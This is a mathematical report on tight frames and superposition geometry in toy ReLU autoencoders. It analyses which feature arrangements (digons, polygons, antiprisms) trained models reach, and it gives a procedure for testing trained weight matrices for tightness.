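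Separate blocks help the toy autoencoder more, because it reconstructs every feature and favours squared lengths near 1 even when the D_i differ. If a triangle and a digon belonged to one tight frame, with D_i of 2/3 and 1/2, their vectors' squared lengths would have to be in the ratio 4 to 3. In separate blocks with different eigenvalues, all the vectors can have length 1. Scherlis and colleagues suggest that this freedom to scale blocks independently is useful in the model of Elhage and colleagues. When they varied sparsity and the relative importance of a feature, the autoencoder had a large region where the feature's D_i stayed close to 1/2, as in a digon, while in the quadratic model it changed steadily between 0 and 1.

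A feature can leave a block gradually while the capacity stays full. For example, one vector of a triangle can lengthen while the other two shorten, with the angles adjusting so that the frame stays tight. The D_i of the longer vector rises from 2/3 towards 1, and the other two fall towards 1/2. When the longer vector's D_i reaches 1, it is perpendicular to the other two, which now form a digon and each have half its squared length. The digon can then grow to full length without changing any D_i.

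The freedom to choose lengths can't explain thirty identical digons, though. An undivided unit-norm tight frame of 60 vectors has the same lengths and the same D_i, so any preference between the two arrangements must come from how the overlaps are distributed.

### A few large overlaps or many small ones

Six unit vectors in three dimensions show the difference. They can form three perpendicular digons, or they can point along the six lines that join opposite corners of an icosahedron. Both arrangements are unit-norm tight frames with a potential of 12. In the digons, each vector has one overlap of size 1 and four of size 0. Along the icosahedron's diagonals, each has five overlaps of size 1/√5, or about 0.45. The comparison depends on the power to which we raise the overlaps before adding them up:

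| Exponent | Three digons | Icosahedron's diagonals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 13.4 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 1.2 |

*Toy Models and Tegum Products* (Jermyn, 2022) makes a general argument of this kind. It assumes that the loss is a sum over pairs of features, that perpendicular pairs add nothing to the loss, and that a pair with overlap ε adds an amount that grows as ε^α. Here α measures how sensitive the loss is to large interference. Splitting n features equally among K blocks reduces the number of overlapping pairs to about n²/(2K) but crowds the features in each block.

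Jermyn estimated the crowding with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which guarantees that M vectors fit into d dimensions with overlaps of at most about √((ln M)/d), up to a constant. With M = n/K and d = m/K, the loss is proportional to

K^(α/2 − 1) × (ln(n/K))^(α/2).

Ignoring the slowly varying logarithm, the loss falls as K increases if α < 2 and rises if α > 2. At α = 2 the two effects cancel, as they do for the frame potential.

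The original post also derived a formula for the best number of blocks. In a comment, Aryan Bhatt pointed out that this number increased with α, which contradicted the post's conclusion. Jermyn found that the formula left out a cubic term in the lemma, which matters when overlaps are large. Jermyn then repeated the calculation numerically for 100,000 features in 10,000 dimensions. For α up to 2, the best number of blocks now fell as α rose, and slightly above 2, a single block became best.

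Even the corrected calculation doesn't apply to blocks as small as those that toy models form. Its condition on the overlaps, ε²/2 − ε³/3 ≥ 4(ln M)/d, can hold with ε below 1 only if d is greater than 24 ln M. At ten features per dimension, a block needs at least about 180 dimensions to meet this condition. We can use the argument to infer the direction of the preference, but not to predict whether digons or triangles will form.

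### How sensitive is the toy model to large overlaps?

The toy model's sensitivity follows from the costs of the previous section. For two active features with an inner product of −c and no bias, the average error on each output was c²/3 − c³/6. Its exponent, in the sense of a percentage change in cost per percentage change in c, is

α = (4 − 3c)/(2 − c).

It falls from 2 for very small overlaps to 1 for a digon, again because the ReLU limits how wrong an active output can be. Negative overlaps therefore favour concentration into small blocks.

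A negative bias has the opposite effect on positive overlaps. If an active feature adds cx to an inactive output with bias −β, where β is between 0 and c, the average squared error is (c − β)³/(3c), and the exponent is (2c + β)/(c − β), which is always above 2. It is about 8 for the pentagon that Chen, Lau and colleagues optimised, where c = 0.42 and β = 0.28. The bias removes small interference entirely, so avoiding large overlaps reduces the error.

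Jermyn uses the effect of the bias to explain why Elhage and colleagues found larger subspaces at higher sparsity. Jermyn argues that when features are dense, all pairs interfere and the average interference matters most, which favours small blocks. This part is less convincing because every pair also interferes in the linear model, where the exponent is exactly 2 and the argument favours no particular block size.

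### Does orthogonality require separate blocks?

Neel Nanda raised a different objection in the comments on Jermyn's post. He asked why a model should divide its features into perpendicular groups, even if it benefits from many perpendicular pairs. Eight evenly spaced vectors in the plane contain many such pairs, since each vector is perpendicular to two others, but they don't divide into perpendicular groups. Jermyn had assumed that many perpendicular pairs implied such a division, and he conceded the point.

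Jermyn then compared two constructions. Dividing n features equally among K blocks gives about n²(1 − 1/K) perpendicular ordered pairs. Overlapping orthonormal bases, which use all m dimensions without dividing them into blocks, give only about nm. Blocks therefore give more perpendicular pairs when n is large, but the comparison did not show whether another arrangement gives even more.

Turán's theorem, a classical result about networks, identifies the arrangement with the most perpendicular pairs of feature vectors. Each feature vector is a point in the network, and two points are connected if their vectors are perpendicular. At most m non-zero vectors in m dimensions can be mutually perpendicular, so no m + 1 points are all connected to each other. By Turán's theorem, such a network has the most connections when its points form m groups of equal or nearly equal size, with every pair from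 different groups connected. In m dimensions, each group must then lie on its own line.

Dividing the features into blocks maximises the number of perpendicular pairs when the blocks are one-dimensional. Nanda had guessed this, and found it odd that trained models also form blocks of two or three dimensions.

### The p-frame potentials

The p-frame potentials, a family of energies from frame theory, show how the exponent affects which arrangements minimise the energy. Each potential is the sum of |w_i·w_j|^q over all ordered pairs of different unit vectors, with the exponent written as q because p already stands for density. *Universal Optimal Configurations for the p-Frame Potentials* (Chen, Gonzales and colleagues, 2019) collects the known minimisers and shows that as q grows without limit, the minimisers approach arrangements whose largest overlap is as small as possible.

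If n is a multiple of m and q is below 2, the minimisers are repeated copies of an orthonormal basis, up to sign changes. *Repeated minimizers of p-frame energies* (Glazyrin and Park, 2019) credits this result to Ehler and Okoudjou. The proof uses the fact that t^q is at least t² for t between 0 and 1, with equality only at 0 and 1. The p-frame potential is therefore at least the frame potential minus n, which is at least n²/m − n. Only tight frames in which every overlap is 0 or ±1 reach this bound, and the only such frames are these repeated bases.

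For n = 2m, if we take two copies of a basis and reverse the vectors in one copy, we get m perpendicular digons. When the exponent q is above 2, an equiangular tight frame is best wherever one exists. For six vectors in three dimensions, the digons are therefore optimal for every q below 2, and the icosahedron's diagonals are optimal for every q above 2.

The case n = m + 1 accounts for blocks of intermediate size. From numerical experiments, Chen, Gonzales and colleagues conjectured that for every q below 2, the best arrangement is a simplex frame of k + 1 vectors in k dimensions, with each remaining vector perpendicular to everything else. Glazyrin and Park report that a later paper proved it. The potential of such an arrangement is (k + 1)k^(1 − q), so we can work out which k wins:

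- Below q = ln 3/ln 2 ≈ 1.58, the shared block is a digon.
- Between about 1.58 and 1.71, it is a triangle.
- Between about 1.71 and 1.78, it is a tetrahedron.

The simplex keeps growing as q approaches 2, until it fills the space. The frame potential of these arrangements is m + 2 + 1/k, so it is lowest for the largest simplex, but only by a small margin.

These thresholds fit the earlier result that a digon with a dedicated feature beats the triangle when feature values are uniformly distributed. In the toy model, the pair in a digon adds 8/3 times as much loss as one of the three pairs in a triangle. A pure power law with the same ratio would have an exponent of log₂(8/3), or about 1.42, which is in the range where the digon wins. For on/off features the loss is c², so the exponent is 2 and the simplex wins, as found earlier.

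Less is known about cases with more extra features. Glazyrin and Park prove that for m + j vectors, with j less than m, an orthonormal basis with j of its vectors repeated is optimal for exponents from 1 up to a limit. Flipping the sign of one vector in each repeated pair gives j digons and m − j dedicated features. The limit in their proof is about 1.17 for j = 1 and approaches 1 as j grows, but they conjecture that the true threshold doesn't depend on j or m.

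Beyond 2m features, small exponents favor arrangements that an autoencoder can't use. For five vectors in the plane and exponents up to 1.3, Glazyrin and Park show that placing three vectors on one axis and two on the other minimizes the p-frame potential. At least two of the three must then point the same way, and no decoder can tell those features apart. The potential ignores signs, so two identical vectors add no more to it than the two opposite vectors of a digon. For exponents above 6, a result of Chen, Gonzales and colleagues implies that five evenly spaced lines are the unique optimum, and the vectors of a regular pentagon lie along exactly those lines. With its bias, the toy model has an exponent of about 8 for the pentagon's positive overlaps, which is within the range where the pentagon's lines are optimal.

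Spreading the overlaps also works better under a stricter standard of reconstruction. Ivanitskiy and colleagues use the same ReLU autoencoder for on/off features, but require only that it identify which features are active. They prove that with an equiangular tight frame and a suitable bias, it can do this for every set of active features up to a size of order √m. Perpendicular digons fail with just two active features if both belong to the same digon, because they cancel and leave the hidden vector at zero. Such failures add little to the expected squared error when they are rare, which is why digons can be optimal for the toy model.

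## Which of the observed shapes are exact tight frames or simplex frames?

Elhage and colleagues use eight shapes to describe their trained models. Five of them (the digon, triangle, tetrahedron, pentagon and octahedron) are exact tight frames when their vectors have equal length, and the first three are also simplex frames. The two bipyramids are not tight, but each is a union of tight blocks. The square antiprism is tight at only one height, and the toy model's loss is lowest at a slightly different one.

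The figures below are for unit vectors. In the last two rows, h is the distance of each vertex from the horizontal plane through the centre.

| Shape | n | m | Eigenvalues of F | D_i | Tight? | Simplex frame? | Union of tight blocks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digon | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | Yes | Yes | Yes, one |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 3/2, 3/2 | 2/3 | Yes | Yes | Yes, one |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 4/3, 4/3, 4/3 | 3/4 | Yes | Yes | Yes, one |
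| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 5/2, 5/2 | 2/5 | Yes | No | Yes, one |
| Octahedron | 6 | 3 | 2, 2, 2 | 1/2 | Yes | No | Yes, three digons |
| Triangular bipyramid | 5 | 3 | 3/2, 3/2, 2 | 2/3 (three), 1/2 (two) | No | No | Yes, triangle and digon |
| Pentagonal bipyramid | 7 | 3 | 5/2, 5/2, 2 | 2/5 (five), 1/2 (two) | No | No | Yes, pentagon and digon |
| Square antiprism, equal edges | 8 | 3 | 2.09, 2.96, 2.96 | 0.366 | No | No | No |
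| Square antiprism, h² = 1/3 | 8 | 3 | 8/3, 8/3, 8/3 | 3/8 | Yes | No | Yes, one |

Elhage and colleagues found the shapes by plotting D_i for every feature over a range of sparsities. The values clustered at 3/4, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and 3/8, and the researchers matched each cluster to a shape. The bipyramids had no cluster of their own. Five features sharing three dimensions equally would each have D_i = 3/5, but the triangular bipyramid's features had values of 2/3 and 1/2, which are the values for a triangle and a digon. Likewise, the pentagonal bipyramid gives 2/5 and 1/2 rather than the equal share of 3/7.

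The eigenvalues in the table assume vectors of length 1, but the D_i of a block don't change when the whole block is rescaled. The pentagonal bipyramid can therefore be nearly tight or far from tight with the same D_i. At zero bias, the best squared length for the pentagon's vectors was about 0.84, which lowers the pentagon's eigenvalue from 2.5 to 2.10. The digon's eigenvalue stays at 2, so the bipyramid is nearly a tight frame, with unequal lengths. With the bias and length that Chen, Lau and colleagues found for the pentagon, its eigenvalue rises to about 3.4 and the bipyramid is far from tight.

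### The symmetry criterion

Many of these shapes are tight because of their symmetry. A symmetry of a shape is a rotation or reflection that maps its set of vertices to itself. If the symmetries can carry any vertex to any other, and no line, plane or other nonzero subspace smaller than the whole space is mapped to itself by all of them, then the vertices form an equal-norm tight frame.

The earlier argument for the triangle also applies here. Each symmetry maps every eigenspace of F to itself, and by assumption the only non-zero subspace that all the symmetries map to itself is the whole space, so F has a single eigenvalue. This step doesn't need the condition on the vertices, but that condition ensures that they all have the same length and the same D_i, which must then be m/n.

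Vale and Waldron start from a group of symmetries instead of a shape. They call the group irreducible if it leaves no proper subspace fixed, and prove that applying every member of an irreducible group to any non-zero vector produces a tight frame. Conversely, if every non-zero vector produces a tight frame, the group is irreducible. They note that Brauer and Coxeter had proved a closely related result in 1940. Their longer paper, *Tight frames and their symmetries* (2004), uses groups in this way to construct tight frames with prescribed symmetries.

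A regular polygon with n ≥ 3 corners satisfies the criterion because a rotation by 360/n degrees moves every line through the centre to a different line. Checking the pentagon by hand would mean showing that the squares of five cosines and the squares of the five matching sines each add up to 5/2, and that the five products of cosine and sine add up to zero. The digon satisfies the criterion trivially, because a line has no proper subspace except zero.

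Vale and Waldron cover all five Platonic solids, including the tetrahedron and octahedron, with one argument. If the symmetries of a Platonic solid left a line fixed, they would also leave the perpendicular plane fixed. The group would then be one of the finite symmetry groups of the plane, which are all cyclic or dihedral, like those of a regular polygon, but none of the five solids has such a group.

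The criterion doesn't apply to bipyramids and antiprisms because all their symmetries preserve a special axis. A bipyramid also fails the condition on vertices, unless it is an octahedron, because no symmetry carries a tip to a corner of the base. *Group frames with several generators* (Iverson, 2016) calls the case without irreducibility "considerably more complicated", especially when a shape combines the orbits of several starting vectors, as a bipyramid does with one for the tips and another for the base. *The Construction of G-Invariant Finite Tight Frames* (Vale and Waldron, 2015) classifies all finite tight frames that a given group leaves unchanged.

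We can check whether the shapes in the table are tight without the full classification. Their symmetries fix the axis but no line in the perpendicular plane, so F has one eigenvalue along the axis and one throughout the plane, and the frame is tight exactly when these are equal. For a bipyramid whose base is a regular k-gon, the eigenvalues are 2 along the axis and k/2 in the plane, so the only tight one is the octahedron, with k = 4.

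A shape with a special axis can still be tight. Bodmann and Haas (2014), in *Frame potentials and the geometry of frames*, point out that irreducibility is sufficient for tightness but not necessary. Their example is harmonic frames, which come from the repeated action of commuting symmetries. The square antiprism can be such a frame. If we start from any vertex and repeatedly turn it by 45 degrees about the axis and reflect it in the horizontal plane, we reach the other seven. Whether the antiprism is tight depends only on the height of the starting vertex.

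### The square antiprism

A square antiprism consists of two horizontal squares, one above the other, with one turned by 45 degrees. The following calculation, which is original to this report, uses eight unit vectors, four at height h and four at height −h, so each is √(1 − h²) from the vertical axis.

The squared heights add up to 8h². The squared distances from the axis add up to 8(1 − h²), shared equally between the two horizontal directions. The eigenvalues of F are therefore

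8h², 4(1 − h²) and 4(1 − h²).

They are equal only if h² = 1/3. Each vector satisfies 1/D_i = w_iᵀFw_i, which gives

1/D_i = 4(1 − h²)² + 8h⁴.

The best-known version of the antiprism has edges of equal length. Each side of the two squares has squared length 2(1 − h²), and each edge between the squares has squared length 4h² + (2 − √2)(1 − h²). Setting these equal gives 4h² = √2(1 − h²), so h² ≈ 0.261. The eigenvalues are then about 2.09, 2.96 and 2.96, and D_i is about 0.366 instead of 3/8.

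To find the height that the toy model's loss favours, start with the one-sided potential, which determines the loss on inputs with one active feature when the bias is zero. Each vertex has positive inner products with four others. Two are its neighbours in the same square, with an inner product of h². The other two are the nearest vertices of the other square, with an inner product of (1 − h²)/√2 − h². The one-sided potential of all eight vectors is therefore

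16h⁴ + 16((1 − h²)/√2 − h²)²,

as long as the second inner product is positive. Setting the derivative with respect to h² to zero gives

h² = (1 + 3√2)/17 ≈ 0.308.

At this height the eigenvalues are about 2.47, 2.77 and 2.77. The best antiprism is therefore not tight, although it comes close.

For the electric charges of the Thomson problem, numerically minimising the Coulomb energy over h gives h² ≈ 0.314, so the charges don't form a tight frame either.

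| Arrangement | h² | D_i | Frame potential | One-sided potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antiprism with equal edges | 0.261 | 0.366 | 21.83 | 2.18 |
| Antiprism with lowest one-sided potential | 0.308 | 0.374 | 21.39 | 2.04 |
| Antiprism with lowest Coulomb energy | 0.314 | 0.374 | 21.37 | 2.05 |
| Tight antiprism | 1/3 | 0.375 | 21.33 | 2.08 |
| Cube | 1/3 | 0.375 | 21.33 | 2.67 |

The cube is in the table because turning one of its horizontal faces by 45 degrees produces the tight antiprism. F stays the same throughout the turn because each square contributes the same amount to F at any angle. The frame potential therefore can't explain why a model would learn the antiprism rather than the cube, but the one-sided potential can.

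A plot of D_i would hardly show the difference between the best antiprism and the tight one. Writing h² = 1/3 + δ, the eigenvalues become 8/3 + 8δ and 8/3 − 4δ, while

1/D_i = 8/3 + 12δ².

The eigenvalues change in proportion to δ, but D_i changes only in proportion to δ². At the best height, the larger eigenvalue is 12 per cent above the smaller one, yet D_i falls short of 3/8 by less than 0.3 per cent. All eight features have the same D_i at every height, so they always form a single line in the plot.

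Allowing the vectors to change length together doesn't alter the best height, but it does show the antiprism's advantage over other arrangements. With the best common length at zero bias, storing eight features as an antiprism gives a one-feature error of 1.63, in units where dropping a feature adds 1. The error is 1.80 for a pentagonal bipyramid with one feature dropped, and 2 for either an octahedron with two features dropped or a cube that stores all eight.

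A negative bias moves the optimum further from tightness. At h² = 0.308, the two kinds of positive inner product are about 0.31 and 0.18. The bias makes the loss grow faster than the square of a positive inner product, so reducing the larger one matters more, and the best height moves towards the antiprism with equal edges, where both are 0.26. As a rough guide, replacing the square with the eighth power, which was about the right exponent for the optimised pentagon, gives h² ≈ 0.269 and D_i ≈ 0.368. A trained antiprism may therefore be noticeably less tight than the optimum at zero bias, but its D_i would still be within 2 per cent of 3/8.

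### Two claims about tight frames

Ivanov and colleagues make two claims about these shapes that their theorems don't prove. The first is that their decomposition into tight frames completely describes the geometries of the toy model, including the square antiprism. They list the antiprism as eight vectors in three dimensions with D_i = 3/8, but they get this value from a lemma that assumes the vectors form a tight frame.

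The decomposition theorem is correct and covers the bipyramids. It requires the D_i to add up to the rank of W, but an antiprism meets this condition only at h² = 1/3. At any height between 0 and 1, each vertex has a leverage score of 3/8, but its D_i is lower unless the antiprism is tight. The eight D_i add up to 2.99 at the best height for zero bias and 2.93 at the height that makes the edges equal, compared with a rank of 3. When the antiprism isn't tight, every vector has a component in each of two eigenspaces, and the shape can't be divided into perpendicular blocks.

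The claim holds approximately. Ivanov and colleagues also analyse models that fall slightly short of full capacity, and an antiprism near the best height fits that analysis well. But the near-saturation in their training runs isn't evidence that antiprisms are exactly tight, because an antiprism that isn't tight would use almost as much capacity.

Their second statement is that a tight frame of d + 1 features in d dimensions, with frame operator ((d + 1)/d)·I, must be a simplex. For unit vectors this is true only up to reversals, as the earlier classification showed. Waldron writes out the sign patterns for three vectors in the plane. In general, reversing k vectors of a simplex frame makes k(d + 1 − k) of the inner products positive. The one-sided potential rises from zero to

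2k(d + 1 − k)/d².

For the tetrahedron, this is 2/3 after one reversal and 8/9 after two.

Vectors of unequal length provide another counterexample. We can scale down the earlier tight frame, whose vectors have squared lengths 2, 3 and 3, so that its frame operator is (3/2)·I, the same as the equilateral triangle's.

The formal corollary after this statement avoids both problems by requiring the kernel of the Gram matrix G, the vectors that G sends to zero, to consist of the multiples of (1, 1, ..., 1). For a tight frame with frame bound λ, this forces G to be λ(I − J/(d + 1)), where J is the matrix of ones. The vectors then have equal lengths and equal, negative inner products, so the frame is a simplex. A trained ReLU model would probably avoid the reversed versions anyway, but because of the loss rather than tightness.

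### Testing a trained matrix

The results above suggest a short procedure for deciding, within a chosen tolerance, what kind of frame a trained W contains.

1. **Lengths.** Calculate ‖w_i‖² for every column, and set aside the columns close to zero. Check whether the remaining lengths are equal. If they fall into a few distinct groups, keep the groups in mind, because separate blocks can have different lengths.

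2. **Eigenvalues of F.** Recalculate F from the remaining columns. If all its eigenvalues agree within the tolerance, the whole set is a tight frame. If the lengths also agree, it is an equal-norm tight frame. D_i is a poor substitute for this step, as the antiprism shows.

3. **Residuals.** If the eigenvalues differ, test whether each feature is an eigenvector of F. The best candidate for its eigenvalue is λ_i = w_iᵀFw_i/‖w_i‖², and the relative residual is ‖Fw_i − λ_iw_i‖/(λ_i‖w_i‖). Ivanov and colleagues prove that this equals the standard deviation of the eigenvalues that w_i mixes, divided by their mean, when each eigenvalue is weighted by the share of w_i's squared length in its eigenspace. If every residual is zero, the features form a union of tight blocks. Both bipyramids pass. The antiprism has a residual of about 0.05 at the best height for zero bias and 0.14 with equal edges.

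4. **Blocks.** Connect two features if their inner product is clearly different from zero, and find the connected groups. Elhage and colleagues draw their feature graphs in much the same way, with disconnected parts corresponding to different factors of a tegum product. This step is necessary because perpendicular digons, such as those of an octahedron, share an eigenvalue. Nearly equal eigenvalues cause a similar problem. With eigenvalues of 2 and 2.10, as in the pentagonal bipyramid at zero bias, even a feature that mixes both eigenspaces has a residual of at most about 0.024. Once the groups are known, repeat the test for tightness within the span of each one.

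5. **Signs and kernel of G.** Suppose that a tight group has one more feature than the number of dimensions it spans. The kernel of its own Gram matrix is then a line, so take any non-zero vector on that line. If its entries are all equal, the group is a simplex frame, up to a common scale. If they are equal in size but differ in sign, some of the simplex's vectors are reversed. If they differ in size, the features have unequal lengths.

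For larger groups, the kernel has more than one dimension, and we have to identify the shape from the entries of G. Vale and Waldron show in *Tight frames and their symmetries* that the Gram matrix determines a tight frame, and Bodmann and Haas prove more generally that two frames have the same Gram matrix exactly when a rotation or reflection turns one into the other. We can therefore compare G with the Gram matrix of a candidate shape, allowing for a different numbering of the features. A useful first check is whether every column of G contains the same magnitudes in some order. Bodmann and Haas call this property equidistribution and prove it for Parseval frames generated by a group from a single vector.

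The cube and the tight antiprism pass this first check and have the same F, but their Gram matrices differ. In the cube's matrix, the off-diagonal entries of each column are 1/3 (three times), −1/3 (three times) and −1 (once). In the tight antiprism's matrix, they are 1/3 (twice), 0.14 (twice), −1/3 (once) and −0.80 (twice).

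## What arrangements do trained toy models reach?

Trained toy models usually come close to a union of tight blocks, and sometimes to a single tight frame. When a trained model isn't tight, the arrangement with the lowest loss may not be tight either, or training may have stopped before reaching it. Experiments have produced both cases, as well as runs that ended in a tight frame that wasn't the best one available.

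### Shapes in the density sweep

Elhage and colleagues trained their main uniform model, with 400 features and 30 hidden dimensions, over a range of densities. Since ‖W‖² roughly counts the stored features, m/‖W‖² estimates the number of dimensions per stored feature. This ratio falls as the features become sparser, but it has plateaus at 1 and 1/2. At the second plateau, which covers a wide range of densities, the model stores about 60 features as 30 digons.

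Most of the shapes are visible only in the clusters of D_i described in the previous section, not in the plateaus. There is no cluster at 1, because a model trained on dense features doesn't single out individual features. The average falls as features become sparser, so the tetrahedra (3/4) and triangles (2/3) belong to the denser side of the digons' range, and the pentagons (2/5) and square antiprisms (3/8) to the sparser side.

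With five features of unequal importance in two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found two perpendicular features when the data were dense, two digons at a density of 0.2, and a pentagon at 0.1.

This order is consistent with the earlier result that a digon with a dedicated feature beats a triangle at low density, because that comparison forced exactly three features into a plane. The large model has hundreds of spare features, so it can add a fourth and store two digons in the same plane instead of a triangle.

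### With enough features, the best blocks are all alike

If the features form perpendicular blocks, each output depends only on the features in its own block. The total loss is then the sum of the blocks' losses, plus the variance σ² = p/3 − p²/4 for each dropped feature. With features to spare, we can rank the blocks by how much loss they save per dimension, compared with dropping their features. At unit length and zero bias, the earlier formulas give these savings:

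- a dedicated feature saves p/3 − p²/4
- a digon saves 2p/3 − 5p²/6
- a triangle saves p/2 − 9p²/16 − p³/16.

The digon is the best of these at densities below 4/7, and the dedicated feature is best above that. The triangle is never best in this comparison, but it might be over a narrow range if the model also adjusts lengths and biases, which can help a good deal at such high densities.

On the sparse side, a plane can hold either a pentagon or two digons. The pentagon is the better arrangement once its loss falls below σ² + 2p²/3. A rough estimate puts this change at a density of about 0.2, using the lengths and biases that Chen and colleagues found for the pentagon and adding the errors from several active features. This agrees fairly well with the five-feature model.

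Elhage and colleagues report that doubling the hidden dimensions doubles the number of features learned. The ranking explains this result, because a model with twice as many hidden dimensions has room for twice as many copies of the best block. It also explains why n hardly matters once it is much larger than m.

Unless two shapes tie, the best union of blocks consists of copies of a single shape. The hidden space has 30 dimensions, and 30 is divisible by 1, 2 and 3, so copies of any observed shape could fill it. The result would be an equal-norm tight frame for every shape except the antiprism. But Elhage and colleagues also found triangles and digons together in the same models, and such a mixture isn't tight at unit length. With 400 features, the mixture is probably a near tie or a failure to reach the optimum. In three dimensions, five features are too few to form three digons, so a non-tight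 arrangement can be the true optimum.

### A sweep of 3,200 runs

Ivanov and colleagues ran a much larger sweep, with 1,024 features of equal importance. They used 32 values of m from 16 to 512 and 50 sparsities from 0 to 0.99, with two random seeds for each combination. Across the 3,200 runs, the sum of the D_i was close to m, but it fell slightly short at high sparsity. Because W still had full rank there, their capacity theorem implies that the shortfall came from features that are not exact eigenvectors of F.

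They also tested a consequence of that theorem. If all the features in a cluster are eigenvectors of F with eigenvalue λ, then D_i = ‖w_i‖²/λ, so plotting D_i against squared length gives points on a line through the origin with slope 1/λ. For each cluster, they measured how well a line fitted, how far its slope was from 1/λ, and how much of each feature's squared length lay in its main eigenspace. The fit was best at low sparsity. At high sparsity, some features were spread over several eigenspaces. They report the same linear relation in a model with 256 hidden dimensions whose feature sparsities ranged from 0.1 to 0.9.

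Ivanov and colleagues attribute the pattern to stronger interference between dense features, which forces them into tighter configurations. The densest runs have a simpler explanation. When every feature is active, the model behaves much like a linear one, whose optimum is any Parseval frame. At such an optimum, F = I, every vector is an eigenvector, D_i equals ‖w_i‖² and the D_i sum to m, so the model passes both tests perfectly without forming any digons or triangles.

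This matters because much of the sweep is dense. If the 50 sparsities are evenly spaced, half of them correspond to densities above 0.5 and only five to densities below 0.1, where we expect pentagons and larger shapes. The linear fit is also less informative for sparse features. If all the features in a cluster have lengths close to 1, the points nearly coincide, and a line may fit them poorly even if the block is nearly tight.

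The departures at high sparsity could come from non-tight optima, such as antiprisms, or from runs that stopped too early. Neither near-saturation nor the linear fit shows which explanation is right, because both describe the weights without comparing their loss with that of other arrangements.

### Does training preserve tight frames?

Ivanov and colleagues put forward only as a hypothesis that these arrangements remain stable under gradient descent. Their analysis starts from the equation

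dG/dt = −(GΦ + ΦG),

which describes how the Gram matrix changes under gradient flow, where Φ is the symmetrised gradient of the loss with respect to G. If Φ commutes with the projections onto the eigenspaces of G, these eigenspaces stop rotating. Ivanov and colleagues show that this happens when G and Φ share a strong enough symmetry, as they do for a simplex frame.

They then state the result for all tight frames under uniform sparsity, which is too broad. For example, two orthonormal bases of the plane at a relative angle of 120 degrees form a tight frame, but turning one basis further, so that the four vectors approach the corners of a square, lowers the one-sided potential. At zero bias, training on inputs with one active feature would therefore turn the bases and rotate the eigenspaces of G.

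Even where the symmetry argument works, it shows only that the eigenspaces stay fixed. A proof of stability would also have to show that the arrangement recovers from small disturbances.

### Regular polygons as critical points

For two hidden dimensions, Chen and colleagues proved that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points of the one-feature loss. These polygons remain critical points when the model drops further features. The four-cornered case is the square, or two perpendicular digons. For five to eight corners, they also found that the loss rises in every direction except symmetries and harmless changes to a dropped feature, so these polygons are local minima.

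In the table below, dropping a feature adds 1 to the loss, as in the earlier comparison of pentagons and hexagons. The last column gives the loss avoided per dimension, which is half the difference between the number of corners and the loss.

| Polygon | Length | Bias | Loss | Saved per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Pentagon | 1.17 | −0.28 | 0.24 | 2.38 |
| Hexagon | 1.32 | −0.62 | 0.87 | 2.57 |
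| Heptagon | 1.45 | −0.97 | 1.75 | 2.63 |
| Octagon | 1.55 | −1.29 | 2.77 | 2.61 |

All five are equal-norm tight frames. With eight features, the octagon has a slightly higher loss than a heptagon with one feature dropped, which has a loss of 2.75. A model that settled into the octagon would have a tight frame at a local minimum, but not the global one. This ranking applies only when inputs have a single active feature. When several are active, the larger polygons have more interference, which is presumably why the density sweep has no clear cluster at the heptagon's value of 2/7.

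Chen and colleagues conjecture that no regular polygon with more than eight corners is a critical point unless the number of corners is a multiple of 4. They found no counterexamples in the cases they checked, which went up to 203 corners. But they searched only for biases too weak to cancel any positive overlap, and in a larger polygon the bias can cancel the smaller positive overlaps. With nine corners, for example, a length of about 1.62 and a bias of about −1.54 satisfy their equations if we leave out the overlaps between second neighbours, which this bias cancels. The regular nine-sided polygon therefore appears to be a critical point, with a loss of about 3.87.

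### How training moves between polygons

Chen and colleagues trained models with six features and two hidden dimensions to see which of these points training visits. They used 1,000 inputs, each with one active feature. They started the models close to a square, with a little random noise, so that training would pass through high-loss arrangements early on. They then ran stochastic gradient descent for 4,500 passes through the data.

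Many of the squares had "dead" corners, which are features with biases so negative that the ReLU always outputs zero for them. In a typical run, the model began near a square with one dead corner and two unstored features with small positive biases. One of the unstored features then replaced the dead corner, and the other joined the square to form a pentagon. The loss stayed nearly flat between these events and dropped suddenly at each one, from 2.75 to 1.88 and then to 1.24 in the units of the table.

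Of 30 runs with different random seeds, seven moved from one critical point to another. Three formed a pentagon and four ended as squares, though two of the squares still had dead corners. Chen and colleagues also started 400 runs from more varied weights and saw plateaus at the same loss values. They never saw a pentagon turn into a hexagon, although the hexagon has a lower loss.

The ReLU helps explain why. Suppose the model has formed a pentagon and the sixth feature has zero length and a negative bias. Its output is zero for every input and stays zero under small changes to its weights or bias, so the gradient for this feature is zero. If the sixth feature has a positive bias instead, it does receive a gradient, but Chen and colleagues show that the pentagon is still a local minimum when this bias takes its best value. In either case, gradient descent would have to increase the loss to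 reach the hexagon.

A Bayesian comparison shows that gradient descent failed to reach the hexagon despite having enough data to favour it. Chen and colleagues sampled weights from the posterior, the probability distribution over weights given the training data. With N training inputs, the posterior probability of the region around a critical point is roughly proportional to exp(−(NL + λ log N + c)), where L is the loss, λ measures how many directions in weight space raise the loss, and c is a constant that depends on the prior. The hexagon has a lower L but a higher λ, 8.5 against 7 for the pentagon, because it also constrains the sixth feature. The formula predicts that the hexagon becomes more probable above about 600 inputs, and in the samples the change came between 600 and 700. The gradient descent runs used 1,000 inputs but still stopped at the pentagon or earlier.

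These runs clearly fail to reach the optimum, but a test for tightness would not detect this, because the pentagon, the hexagon and a complete square are all tight.

Weights can also depart from tightness without affecting the loss. If the sixth feature's bias is negative enough, its vector can point in any direction as long as it is shorter than about 0.24, because the biases of the five pentagon features cancel the interference it causes. This vector makes one eigenvalue of F up to 1.7 per cent larger than the other. Chen and colleagues allow a vector as long as about 0.53, but at that length it could push the outputs of inactive features above zero. Leaving out the columns of unstored features before testing for tightness, as suggested earlier, removes this departure.

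### Stuck runs and sudden jumps

Elhage and colleagues had the same trouble with gradient descent at a density of 0.05, so they fitted each model several times and kept the solution with the lowest loss. Models with two hidden dimensions were much harder to train than models with three.

*Toy Models of Superposition* also plots the loss of every run, including the failed ones, against the density of one feature. The runs fall on separate curves, one for each shape. This plot is the most direct way to tell a non-tight optimum from a stuck run. A non-tight arrangement with the lowest loss over many restarts is probably optimal, while a run on a higher curve is stuck, whether or not its vectors form a tight frame.

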